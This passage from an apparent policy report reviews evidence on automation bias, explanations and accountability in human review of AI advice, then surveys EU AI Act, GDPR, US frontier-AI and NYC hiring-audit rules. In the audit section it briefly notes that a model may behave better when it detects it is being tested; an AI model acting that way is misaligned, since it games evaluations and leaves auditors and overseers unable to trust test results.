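The harm from the biased model was far larger than the benefit from the standard one. Explanations recovered 2.3 points of the loss, with a margin of error from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have had no effect. Even at the top of that range, more than a third of the damage would remain. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall with explanations while arguing that transparency can be counterproductive. But the fall was larger without explanations, so the experiment is evidence that they failed to help, not that they did harm.

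*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study with a similar result, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% once they also had a heat map. The last gain was not statistically significant. The surgeons saw the heat map last, so it may have had little left to change. The review rated the study's risk of bias as low, one of only eight (15.7%) that it rated this way.

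Other clinical studies are more favourable to explanations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, cites one that varied whether the recommendations were correct and found that clinicians did better overall with explanations. This design can test whether explanations help people catch mistakes, but the overall result again combines following correct advice with rejecting incorrect advice. The review also found overreliance in some studies, particularly when clinicians found the explanations very reassuring or were short of time. Both patterns fit the idea that people check less when checking is harder or seems less worth the effort.

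The effect of explanations seems to depend on experience, perhaps because they mainly persuade people who know less. This would help such people when the AI's advice is right and hurt them when it is wrong. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* reports 2023 work by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians gained most from explanations and experts did not gain significantly. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes skin-diagnosis experiments by Xu and colleagues in which lay people given explanations showed more automation bias, while experienced doctors better resisted incorrect advice. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, explanations of correct advice raised accuracy from 76.4% to 88.9% among lay readers of radiology reports whose first understanding was likely to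 be wrong.

Doctors may not learn a system's weaknesses by using it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports experiments in which physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted AI suggestions. They could only choose whether to treat, and they had much less information than a real patient's notes would give them. They may also have assumed that somebody had already validated the system, although doctors on a ward often assume that too.

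Medical explanations can still be useful when they make the software's advice easier to check. If software recommends a lower dose because a patient's kidneys are failing and links to the kidney test, the doctor can confirm the result in seconds without redoing the whole assessment. VERDICT's links to its source text allow the same kind of check. These links make false statements easy to spot, but they don't reveal an abnormal result that the software failed to mention.

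### Are people and AI better together?

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together. To compare results measured on different scales, the study used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores.

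People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence significantly changed these results. The experiments varied enormously, so explanations may have helped in some tasks and hurt in others without much effect on the average. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on the task, but they had too few studies to detect this.

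What did matter was who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks, and the AI was equally accurate in these two:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
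| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to ignore the AI's advice. If so, a reviewer needs to be skilled at the task herself, and no explanation will fully replace that skill. The finding is a problem for human oversight because agencies tend to buy AI for tasks at which it seems to beat their staff, and staff are least able to correct it on those tasks. AI systems have also improved a great deal since mid-2023, so they probably outperform people more often now.

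These findings don't mean that a hospital should remove its doctors whenever the software scores higher on average. Where law or ethics requires a human decision, the relevant comparison is between humans working with AI and humans working alone, and the gain from adding AI was large.

### Changing when people see the advice

If explanations seldom prompt people to think for themselves, the interface could make them do so. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, divides remedies for overreliance into those that get users to weigh the evidence and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. The first group includes cognitive forcing, such as making people wait before they see an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that when Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing in 2021, people accepted less wrong advice but also less right advice.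 People performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so a hospital that chose software by staff satisfaction would presumably reject those versions.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested the timing of AI advice in three experiments. People judged whether two photographs showed the same man, as a border guard does with a passport. The AI was right 92.5% of the time.

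In the first experiment, 80 people saw advice either automatically or only when they pressed a key. They pressed it on 26.5% of the faces where they had the choice. Overall accuracy was nearly the same either way. People who asked for advice tended to take it, whether it was right or wrong. People who didn't ask avoided some of the AI's errors but also missed correct advice that would have helped.

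In the second, 77 people always saw the advice and could ask for a score showing how similar the faces were. They asked more often when the advice was wrong (19.9% of cases) than when it was right (12.0%), so they had some sense of when to be suspicious. But after asking, they were less likely to follow the advice, and did worse when it was right.

In one condition of the third experiment, 86 people decided for themselves first and saw the AI's advice only if it disagreed with them. They switched to the advice about 59% of the time when it was right and about 16% of the time when it was wrong. Few displays in this literature have produced such a large difference, although people were presumably surer of themselves when their first answer was right.

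The method has a hole in it, however. If the person and the AI make the same mistake, they agree, and nothing prompts a second look. Converted to errors per 1,000 decisions, the results were:

| Type of error | Advice shown from the start | Advice shown only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, and the person's final answer matched it | 21 | 28 |
| AI right, but the person's final answer differed | 56 | 40 |
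| All errors | 77 | 68 |

Of the 28 errors in the first row of the last column, 19 came from people who never saw the advice because they had already made the same mistake. People accepted wrong advice less often, but more of the AI's errors remained. The total fell slightly below the AI's own 75 errors, but the difference between the two ways of showing advice was not statistically significant. Deciding first also means doing the whole task, which takes up much of the time the software was meant to save. There may be time for that in a cancer diagnosis but not in a queue of ten thousand benefit claims.

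The remaining option is to tell people how reliable the advice is in each case. Mishra and colleagues cite several studies in which such signals improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong, but Vaccaro and colleagues found no average benefit from showing confidence. The quality of the signal may explain some of the difference. For example, a model that has learned to recognise the emergency-room scanner can be most confident about the patients it gets wrong.

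## Does being answerable for a decision make people check AI advice?

Changing the display did little to help people catch wrong advice, so much depends on whether they have a reason to look for it. Someone who expects to defend a decision will presumably examine it more carefully before making it. Psychologists were testing this idea by the 1980s, and in the 1990s some of them began testing it on people who used automated aids, mostly in simulated cockpits.

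### How much people miss with an automated aid

*Automation*, Linda Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated missions on a computer. They followed a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. Skitka warned them that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and map never were.

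The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. On average, people with the aid missed 2.44 of those six, while people without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and people followed 3.92 of them on average, though a glance at the gauges or map would have shown the mistake. They guessed that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%, so they hadn't overestimated it. They still responded correctly to more events overall than people without it (88.7 of 100, against 83.7), because the aid was usually right.

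In other experiments, Skitka showed people the aid's recommendation beside the gauges' reading and told them how reliable each was. People had no general preference for the computer. This suggests that the students in the simulator had mostly failed to look at the gauges, rather than looking and disbelieving them. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) calls the failure to look "weak automation bias" and links it to negligence. Strong automation bias means deferring to the system despite knowing of contrary evidence. Accountability seems better suited to the weak kind, since it gives people a motive to look but not a way to decide which source to believe.

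Skitka also tested some common organisational safeguards. With 144 new students, she added a second crew member to half the flights, told some people that they must verify every instruction, and put the word "Verify" beside the instructions on some screens. None of these made a significant difference. Teaching people about the two kinds of error beforehand helped a little. They followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but missed just as many unannounced events. A ministry that requires staff to verify every output, or adds a second official, should therefore measure whether anyone checks more.

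### Imposed accountability and felt accountability

People have little reason to obey an order to verify if nobody will ask whether they did. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues studied two groups of people in a simulated cockpit (*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, 1996). Those who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less prone to automation bias.

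In 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on accountability and automation bias. According to *Check the box!* (2023), a study of hiring software that draws on this work, people answerable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions verified the aid's instructions more and showed less automation bias. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) repeats the finding and presents accountability as a remedy that worked where greater familiarity with AI had not reliably helped.

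Both kinds of accountability gave people a reason to catch the aid's errors. Accountability for speed would not have, yet many offices hold staff accountable mainly for speed. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that time pressure and productivity targets push people towards routinely accepting AI advice instead of scrutinising it.

The result is less certain for professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested accountability with pilots who flew highly automated aircraft. Imposing accountability had no significant effect on the pilots' performance. But when the researchers looked back through the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors.

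Taking accountability to heart may not be what makes people check, because the researchers didn't control who felt accountable. A conscientious pilot probably feels accountable and checks her instruments for the same reason. If so, making a careless colleague feel accountable might not change what he does. The 1996 result may have the same weakness, since it also concerns people who perceived themselves as accountable. The 2000 experiment is better evidence of cause, though flying a simulator in a psychology study is very different from running a benefits office.

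When the pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they also tended to "remember" cues that had not been there. This complicates any kind of accountability, because reviewers learn about a decision largely by asking the person who made it. A doctor may sincerely tell an inquiry that she saw confirming signs on a scan when she saw only the software's output. Records of what she opened, and when, would help check her memory.

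### A reminder of responsibility against a warning about errors

*Check the box!* used such records. Its 93 participants, mostly psychology students, chose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that rated every applicant. The researchers planted three errors in the ratings for each job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it didn't recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors by opening the pages behind the ratings.

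One group received only basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems make errors and that participants should check all the relevant information. A third group read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

| | Basic instructions | Warned about errors | Told they were responsible |
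|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they checked because they felt responsible (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.70 | 3.50 |
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detailed pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, first job (out of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, second job (out of 5) | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

People in the responsibility group were more inclined to say that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible, but the software recorded no significant increase in checking. An employer that relied on a staff survey would have thought the reminder was working. The warning about errors was somewhat more effective, significantly increasing the number of detailed pages people opened for the first job and their use of the most detailed level for the second.

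Neither instruction led to better choices. The task was easy, and every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five, so there was little room for improvement. The groups were also small. For the first job, the responsibility group opened 2.2 more detail pages than the basic group, with a margin of error from 3.9 fewer to 8.2 more. Everyone may also have expected the experimenters to judge them, which would have made the basic group feel accountable too. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a useful effect or establish that a warning works better than a reminder of responsibility, but it shows that quoting the law to people is an unreliable way to make them check.

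### What people expect the forum to ask

*Check the box!* offers another possible reason for the disappointing result. Earlier research found that people performed better when they had to answer for how they made a decision, but not when they had to answer for its outcome. This explanation only partly fits, since the responsibility group did expect questions about its reasoning. But the distinction is still useful for designing reviews. An official who must answer only for bad outcomes can hope that nothing goes wrong, or blame the software if something does. She has to open at least some documents if her supervisor will ask which ones she read before stopping a payment.

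Accountability can also make people guess what those they answer to want to hear. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, note that greater accountability often brings more effort and better decisions, but anticipating a third party's preferences can make decisions worse. In a benefits office, this could easily lead officials to accept the software's recommendations. If managers ask for a written justification only when an official overrules a recommendation, accepting it is safer for her even when she has doubts. Managers could remove that incentive by asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, including ones where she agreed with the software.

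Timing probably matters too, because someone who learns only after a decision that she must explain it can do little except defend it. In an earlier experiment with Dutch participants, Madalina Busuioc and Saar Alon-Barkat found that people followed algorithmic advice selectively, when it matched their stereotypes. *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?* describes their repeat of that experiment, in which participants are randomly assigned to be accountable or not before they decide. In the conference abstract, they hypothesise that accountability will weaken the bias, but they give no results. Their question matters for public administration because more checking might not be enough. An official could carefully check advice that favours a claimant she distrusts, but accept advice that confirms her suspicions without checking it.

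More effort also doesn't always mean catching more errors. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people managed resources alongside an AI agent, and those who expected to justify their strategy took more time and shared more with the agent. That may be good teamwork, but it is little evidence of whether they would have noticed the agent making a mistake.

### When an explanation makes the AI seem responsible

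This section has so far considered accountability without explanations. For the two to support each other, an explanation shouldn't make the reader feel that the decision belongs to the machine. Cummings raised a similar concern years ago in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warning that computer systems could erode accountability if they diminished users' sense of moral agency and responsibility.

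*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this fear with 200 people recruited online. Each person judged whether 12 used cars were worth more or less than $15,000, and could change each answer after seeing an AI system's prediction. For 102 of them, the prediction came with a chart, based on Shapley values, of how much each feature of the car had pushed it up or down. The model was originally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it was right only half the time. Participants got no feedback on their accuracy.

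On average, following the advice led people to correct 0.6 wrong judgements and abandon 1.0 correct ones, so they would have done better without it. After the last car, they filled in a questionnaire about how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the results. Matschak and colleagues then fitted a statistical model linking these answers to the number of correct judgements people abandoned. Each number below is roughly how many standard deviations the second item differs by when the first is one standard deviation higher and the model's other factors are held fixed.

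| Link | Strength |
|---|---|
| Explanations → AI seems transparent | 0.192 |
| AI seems transparent → AI seems responsible | 0.664 |
| AI seems responsible → correct judgements abandoned | 0.327 |
| AI seems transparent → AI seems competent | 0.796 |
| AI seems competent → correct judgements abandoned | 0.265 |
| AI seems transparent → correct judgements abandoned, directly | −0.255 |

Multiplying the links along each route gives its total strength. The route through responsibility comes to 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217, and the route through competence to 0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211. Together they add up to 0.428, which outweighs the helpful direct link of −0.255 and leaves a net harmful effect of 0.173. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can undo their own benefit by making people trust the AI more and hold it more responsible.

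The experiment supports much less than that. It randomised only who saw explanations, so it provides randomised evidence only about the effects of explanations, and those were small. Seeing explanations had a correlation of 0.100 with holding the AI responsible and 0.105 with abandoning correct judgements. The second figure implies that people who saw explanations abandoned about 1.1 correct judgements each, compared with about 0.8 for people who didn't. With 200 participants, neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

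The strong links further down the chain are correlations between variables that nobody controlled, and the causation could easily run the other way. The questionnaire items were about whether the outcome was largely due to the AI's estimation and whether the AI should get credit for most of what people had accomplished. Someone who had just replaced three of her own answers with the AI's would truthfully agree more than someone who had kept all of hers, so her agreement would be a result of following the advice. Matschak and colleagues checked whether trust and responsibility might influence each other, but that doesn't settle whether behaviour influenced the answers.

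In Skitka's study too, the students who most agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds, but they also answered after the task. The two studies, decades apart, found the same association, but neither established whether the attitude or the errors came first.

People can also credit an AI with an outcome and still feel accountable for it. A surgeon might say that a robot did most of the work but still expect to face an inquiry if the patient dies. Participants in the car experiment faced no inquiry and had little at stake. The study suggests a plausible way for explanations to weaken accountability, which is worth testing on people who have to answer to someone for their decisions.

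### What happens to the chain if one part weakens another

Even a moderate effect of this kind could matter, because the chain calculation multiplies its steps. In the invented agency with 500 wrong decisions, accountability raised the number the reviewer corrected from 105 to 168. Suppose the agency then buys explanations that expose every error, and she can still overturn 70% of the errors she notices.

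| Situation | Exposed | Noticed | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original explanations, no added accountability | 60% | 50% | 105 |
| Original explanations, accountability added | 60% | 80% | 168 |
| Perfect explanations, her attention unchanged | 100% | 80% | 280 |
| Perfect explanations, she feels less responsible | 100% | 60% | 210 |
| Perfect explanations, she feels much less responsible | 100% | 48% | 168 |

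In the last row, the perfect explanations have achieved nothing, because they have cancelled as much attention as they repaid. Below 48% they would do net harm. In general, if explanations raise the share of errors exposed from e₁ to e₂ while noticing falls from n₁ to n₂, the agency gains only if

e₂ × n₂ > e₁ × n₁

The more errors the new explanations expose, the more attention the agency can lose before it is worse off. If they exposed 66% of errors instead of 60%, but the share of exposed errors that people noticed fell from 80% to 72%, the agency would catch about 47.5% of all errors, down from 48%. Real explanations probably bring modest improvements like this more often than they expose every error, so the agency has good reason to measure attention before and after it introduces them.

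Accountability could also make explanations more useful. A reviewer who knows that a tribunal will question her may look for weaknesses in an explanation that she would otherwise have missed. Or she may copy the explanation into the file as a ready-made defence. Which she does presumably depends on whether the tribunal accepts the software's reasons as an answer.

An experiment could test this by dividing people into four groups, with explanations, accountability, both or neither, and giving all of them some wrong advice. None of the experiments described so far did this. *Check the box!* comes nearest, since it varied both the instructions and the amount of detail in the dashboard's ratings, and found no interaction between them. But a more detailed rating doesn't explain how the system reached it. In a thesis on the subject, Wilkins remarked on how little research there was at all on accountability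 between people and automation. Sample size may be part of the reason for the gap. With four equal groups, measuring whether explanations change the effect of accountability takes about four times as many people as measuring the average effect of either one with the same precision.

A registered experiment that is due to run until December 2027 will cover some of this ground. Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, plan to have about 400 people forecast demand for products. They vary what people learn about the AI tool's development, training data and reliability, and whether the participant or an outside analytics team answers for the tool's errors. Their main measure is the weight people give to the advice:

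weight = (final forecast − first forecast) / (AI's forecast − first forecast)

Someone who first forecasts 100 sales, sees the AI's forecast of 140 and settles on 130 gives the advice a weight of 0.75. A lower weight would show that people relied on the AI less, which is an improvement only if the advice was bad. The second measure, forecast error, will therefore matter more for calibrated reliance. A further experiment of similar size will separate accountability into who takes the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI's output, which should help show which part changes behaviour. But participants get only general information about the tool, not reasons for individual forecasts, so the experiments won't show whether such reasons make an accountable person more or less careful.

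## What do laws and audits require developers and users of AI to answer for?

People in accountability experiments know that someone will question them, but outside the laboratory, whether anyone will depends largely on the law. A rule creates accountability in Bovens's sense only if it specifies who must answer, to whom, with what information and under what penalty. Many AI rules leave at least one of these unspecified.

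### Explanation and oversight in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because they are used for purposes listed in Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device. The Act calls a system's developer the provider and the organisation using it the deployer.

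Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer, such as a hospital or bank, to interpret its output. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, limits and known risks. The article does not require the provider to give patients or borrowers any information.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Another article requires the deployer to choose overseers with enough competence, training and authority.

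Awareness is a modest aim, since teaching people about automation errors helped only a little in Skitka's experiments. A provider can apparently satisfy Article 14 by including an override button and explaining it well, even if nobody uses it. The Act would test oversight better if it required deployers to insert known errors and report how many their staff caught.

National authorities enforce these duties. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* explains that anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act can complain to them. In the Act as passed, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms. However, each country decides whether and how much to fine its own public bodies, so a benefits office may face no fine.

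Article 86 is the only one of the three that gives the affected person a right. She can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision (quoted in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*). The decision must affect her legally or in a similarly significant way, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only Annex III systems, except those that run critical infrastructure. Annex III includes emergency triage, so a patient whom triage software ranked last could ask why. Article 86 would not help a patient whose tumour an AI-based scanner missed, because medical devices are high-risk under a different part of the Act.

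A bank might tell a rejected borrower that her credit score was the main reason for its refusal. This accurately describes the system's role but gives her nothing to dispute. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. That reading makes the right to explanation useful, but Article 86 of the EU AI Act doesn't state it explicitly. Article 86 is also missing from the Act's list of duties that carry the €15 million fine, so national law determines the penalty.

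### What the 2026 Omnibus postponed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Articles 13 and 14 had been due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

The Omnibus postponed three sections of Chapter III but not the right to an explanation in Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* sets out the amended timetable, which keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. Read literally, this means people have had the right since August. But the Omnibus did postpone the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain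 until December 2027. If that argument fails, the bank must explain a system whose provider doesn't yet have to supply the instructions required by Article 13.

### The €10 phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives Europeans a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. A case about a mobile phone contract settled much of what that phrase means.

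A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman, known in court as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (Recent Developments in European Consumer Law, 2025) reports that her credit score was in fact good. *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (SCL, 2025) reports that an Austrian court found the agency had broken the GDPR by failing to explain the logic behind the assessment. The city of Vienna then had to enforce an order to explain it, and the dispute over what explanation would satisfy the order went to the EU's highest court.

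The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 that an explanation of an automated credit assessment must let the person understand and challenge the decision (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The credit agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. It doesn't have to disclose its algorithm, and a complicated formula would not be a sufficient explanation. The judges suggested telling the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to an authority or court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's, according to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*.

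This is a better standard than the text of Article 86 sets. The words "actually applied" come close to requiring faithfulness, and changing one fact and rerunning the case is a practical way to follow the judges' suggestion. The GDPR also allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. But CK had to go through a complaint, an Austrian court, enforcement proceedings and a court in Luxembourg in a dispute over €10 a month. Hardly anyone would do that, so a company can give poor explanations to thousands of customers before one of them forces it to do better.

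The right CK used also covers only fully automated decisions, while Article 86 extends to decisions that staff make based on a system's output. AlgoSoc published an argument that the newer right may have little practical effect because it is limited to high-risk systems and remains secondary to the GDPR. That may be true of credit, but in public administration an official usually signs the decision, so the wider scope could matter a great deal.

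### American rules for the largest developers

The main American laws of 2026 deal with "frontier" models, the most capable ones, and with accidents or misuse on a large scale. They give a rejected applicant or a misdiagnosed patient no explanation. Here is what each requires:

| Rule | Who answers | To whom | With what | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | State attorney general | Safety practices, incident reports and, for the largest, a yearly outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
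| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | State attorney general and a new state office | Safety protocols and incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 | Organisations that choose to take part | Government Operations Agency | Assessments by approved outside verifiers | None for staying out |
| White House accord | Six companies | Their own boards | Reports from internal teams and an outside auditor | None |

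Illinois is the first state to require third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that, from 2028, developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent auditor annually. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. For a developer earning $20 billion a year, a $3 million fine is 0.015% of revenue, while a 3% fine under the EU's Act would be $600 million. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* also describes confidential reporting channels and whistleblower protections. These may matter more than the fines, since employees often know about a problem long before an auditor arrives.

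New York's RAISE Act also takes effect in January 2027. California focused on auditors. According to the office of its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, SB 813 sets up a voluntary and flexible framework in which the state recognises independent verification organisations with suitable expertise. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed an earlier draft of SB 813 that would have gone further by creating a commission to write audit standards and develop procedures for suspending auditors.

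President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the one-page White House accord of 29 September 2026. It commits each company to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. Trump called this "self-policing" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026), which is accurate. A board is a kind of accountability forum because it can dismiss an executive, but its members answer to shareholders who may profit from a quick release.

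The companies met officials on 3 December and agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The auditor may therefore start work a month before the standards exist.

Congress could still change the state rules. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, would have stopped states from imposing new audit duties on developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed a new version in November that would leave stricter state laws in place. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, add that the new version would require audits of recursive self-improvement,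 in which AI systems help build their successors. Trahan's Republican co-author has not endorsed it. States can also weaken their own laws. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with one based on notices, and the privacy group EPIC said the change removed many safety and testing requirements.

### What an auditor can find out

Two audits of the same triage software can examine different things. One auditor might read the developer's policies and confirm that staff followed them. Another might run the software on test patients, or follow real patients to see who came to harm. Software that passes the first audit could fail the second. The Illinois law requires a compliance audit, which can be only as demanding as the obligations the auditor checks.

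Access limits what the auditor can discover. If a model fails in a fraction f of cases, the chance that n randomly chosen tests reveal no failure is

(1 − f)ⁿ

A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests without a failure. A clean result on 300 cases is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 1%, or almost 1,000 errors in 100,000 decisions. The result is even weaker evidence if the company picked the cases. Testing also misses faults that the test data share with the training data. An auditor whose X-rays all come from one hospital won't notice that the model is recognising the emergency-room X-ray machine rather than disease, though she might if she could see where the training images came from. A model may also behave better than usual if it can detect that it is being tested.

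An auditor's independence depends partly on who pays for the audit. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia raised the conflict of interest that arises when companies select and pay their own auditors, at a panel in December 2026. This arrangement can distort findings even if every auditor is honest. Suppose four competent auditors each independently have a 50% chance of spotting a certain fault. A company that gets a preliminary opinion from all four will find at least one who missed the fault about 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴), and can then hire that auditor. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the auditors, or by making companies disclose every opinion they sought.

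The third limit is the lack of agreed standards. Matt Schruers, who leads a trade association for technology companies, told the same panel that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure and against what. His members might benefit from a long discussion of definitions, but he is right. Financial auditors have common rules to apply. The White House accord doesn't specify a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so one company's clean report won't be comparable with another's.

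### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. They must commission an independent bias audit every year, post the results and notify candidates, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* summarises. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so a year of it could in principle cost more than half a million dollars.

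The audit's central figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = share of a group selected / share of the most-selected group selected

If the software selects 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women, the ratio for women is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70. The employer must publish that figure, but the law sets no minimum. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a rough sign of discrimination, so publishing a ratio of 0.70 gives rejected women evidence for a lawsuit. The ratio doesn't measure whether the tool picks good workers, since a tool that chose at random from a large pool would score close to 1.

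Few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may still have complied with the law, because a company has nothing to post if it uses no such tool or if its tool plays a small enough part in the decision. Under the department's rules, the law applies if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can decide for itself that its recruiters weigh other things as heavily as the tool's output, and outsiders can't see whether they do.

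This boundary is strange because an employer may avoid the audit by having a recruiter look over the scores, even though reviewers often just accept an AI system's output.

Auditors for the State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. They reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, whereas the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The 17 instances are only potential violations, for the same reason that a missing audit report proves little, but the department had missed almost all of the cases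 worth investigating.

The main reason, given in the Comptroller's newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), is that the department had trouble identifying violations when employers neither disclosed that they used AI nor posted an audit. Applicants often didn't know that software had screened them, so they would not have complained about it. The employers who ignored the law most completely were therefore the hardest to catch, while those who posted an unflattering audit exposed themselves to lawsuits. The department might do better to ask the companies that sell hiring software for lists of their customers.

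The city has much the same problem with its own software. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) covers a later state audit and reports that the city relies on its agencies to say which AI tools they use. A city spokesman replied that the latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That could reflect better reporting or more tools, but in either case the total doesn't show how many tools went unreported.

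### Paperwork and changed conduct

Critics say rules like these produce documents instead of better decisions. In New York, most employers didn't produce the documents, and nobody has shown that the few who did changed their software or hired differently. Worse, a published audit can look like evidence of fairness to applicants who don't know that the law lets employers keep using the software whatever ratio they publish.

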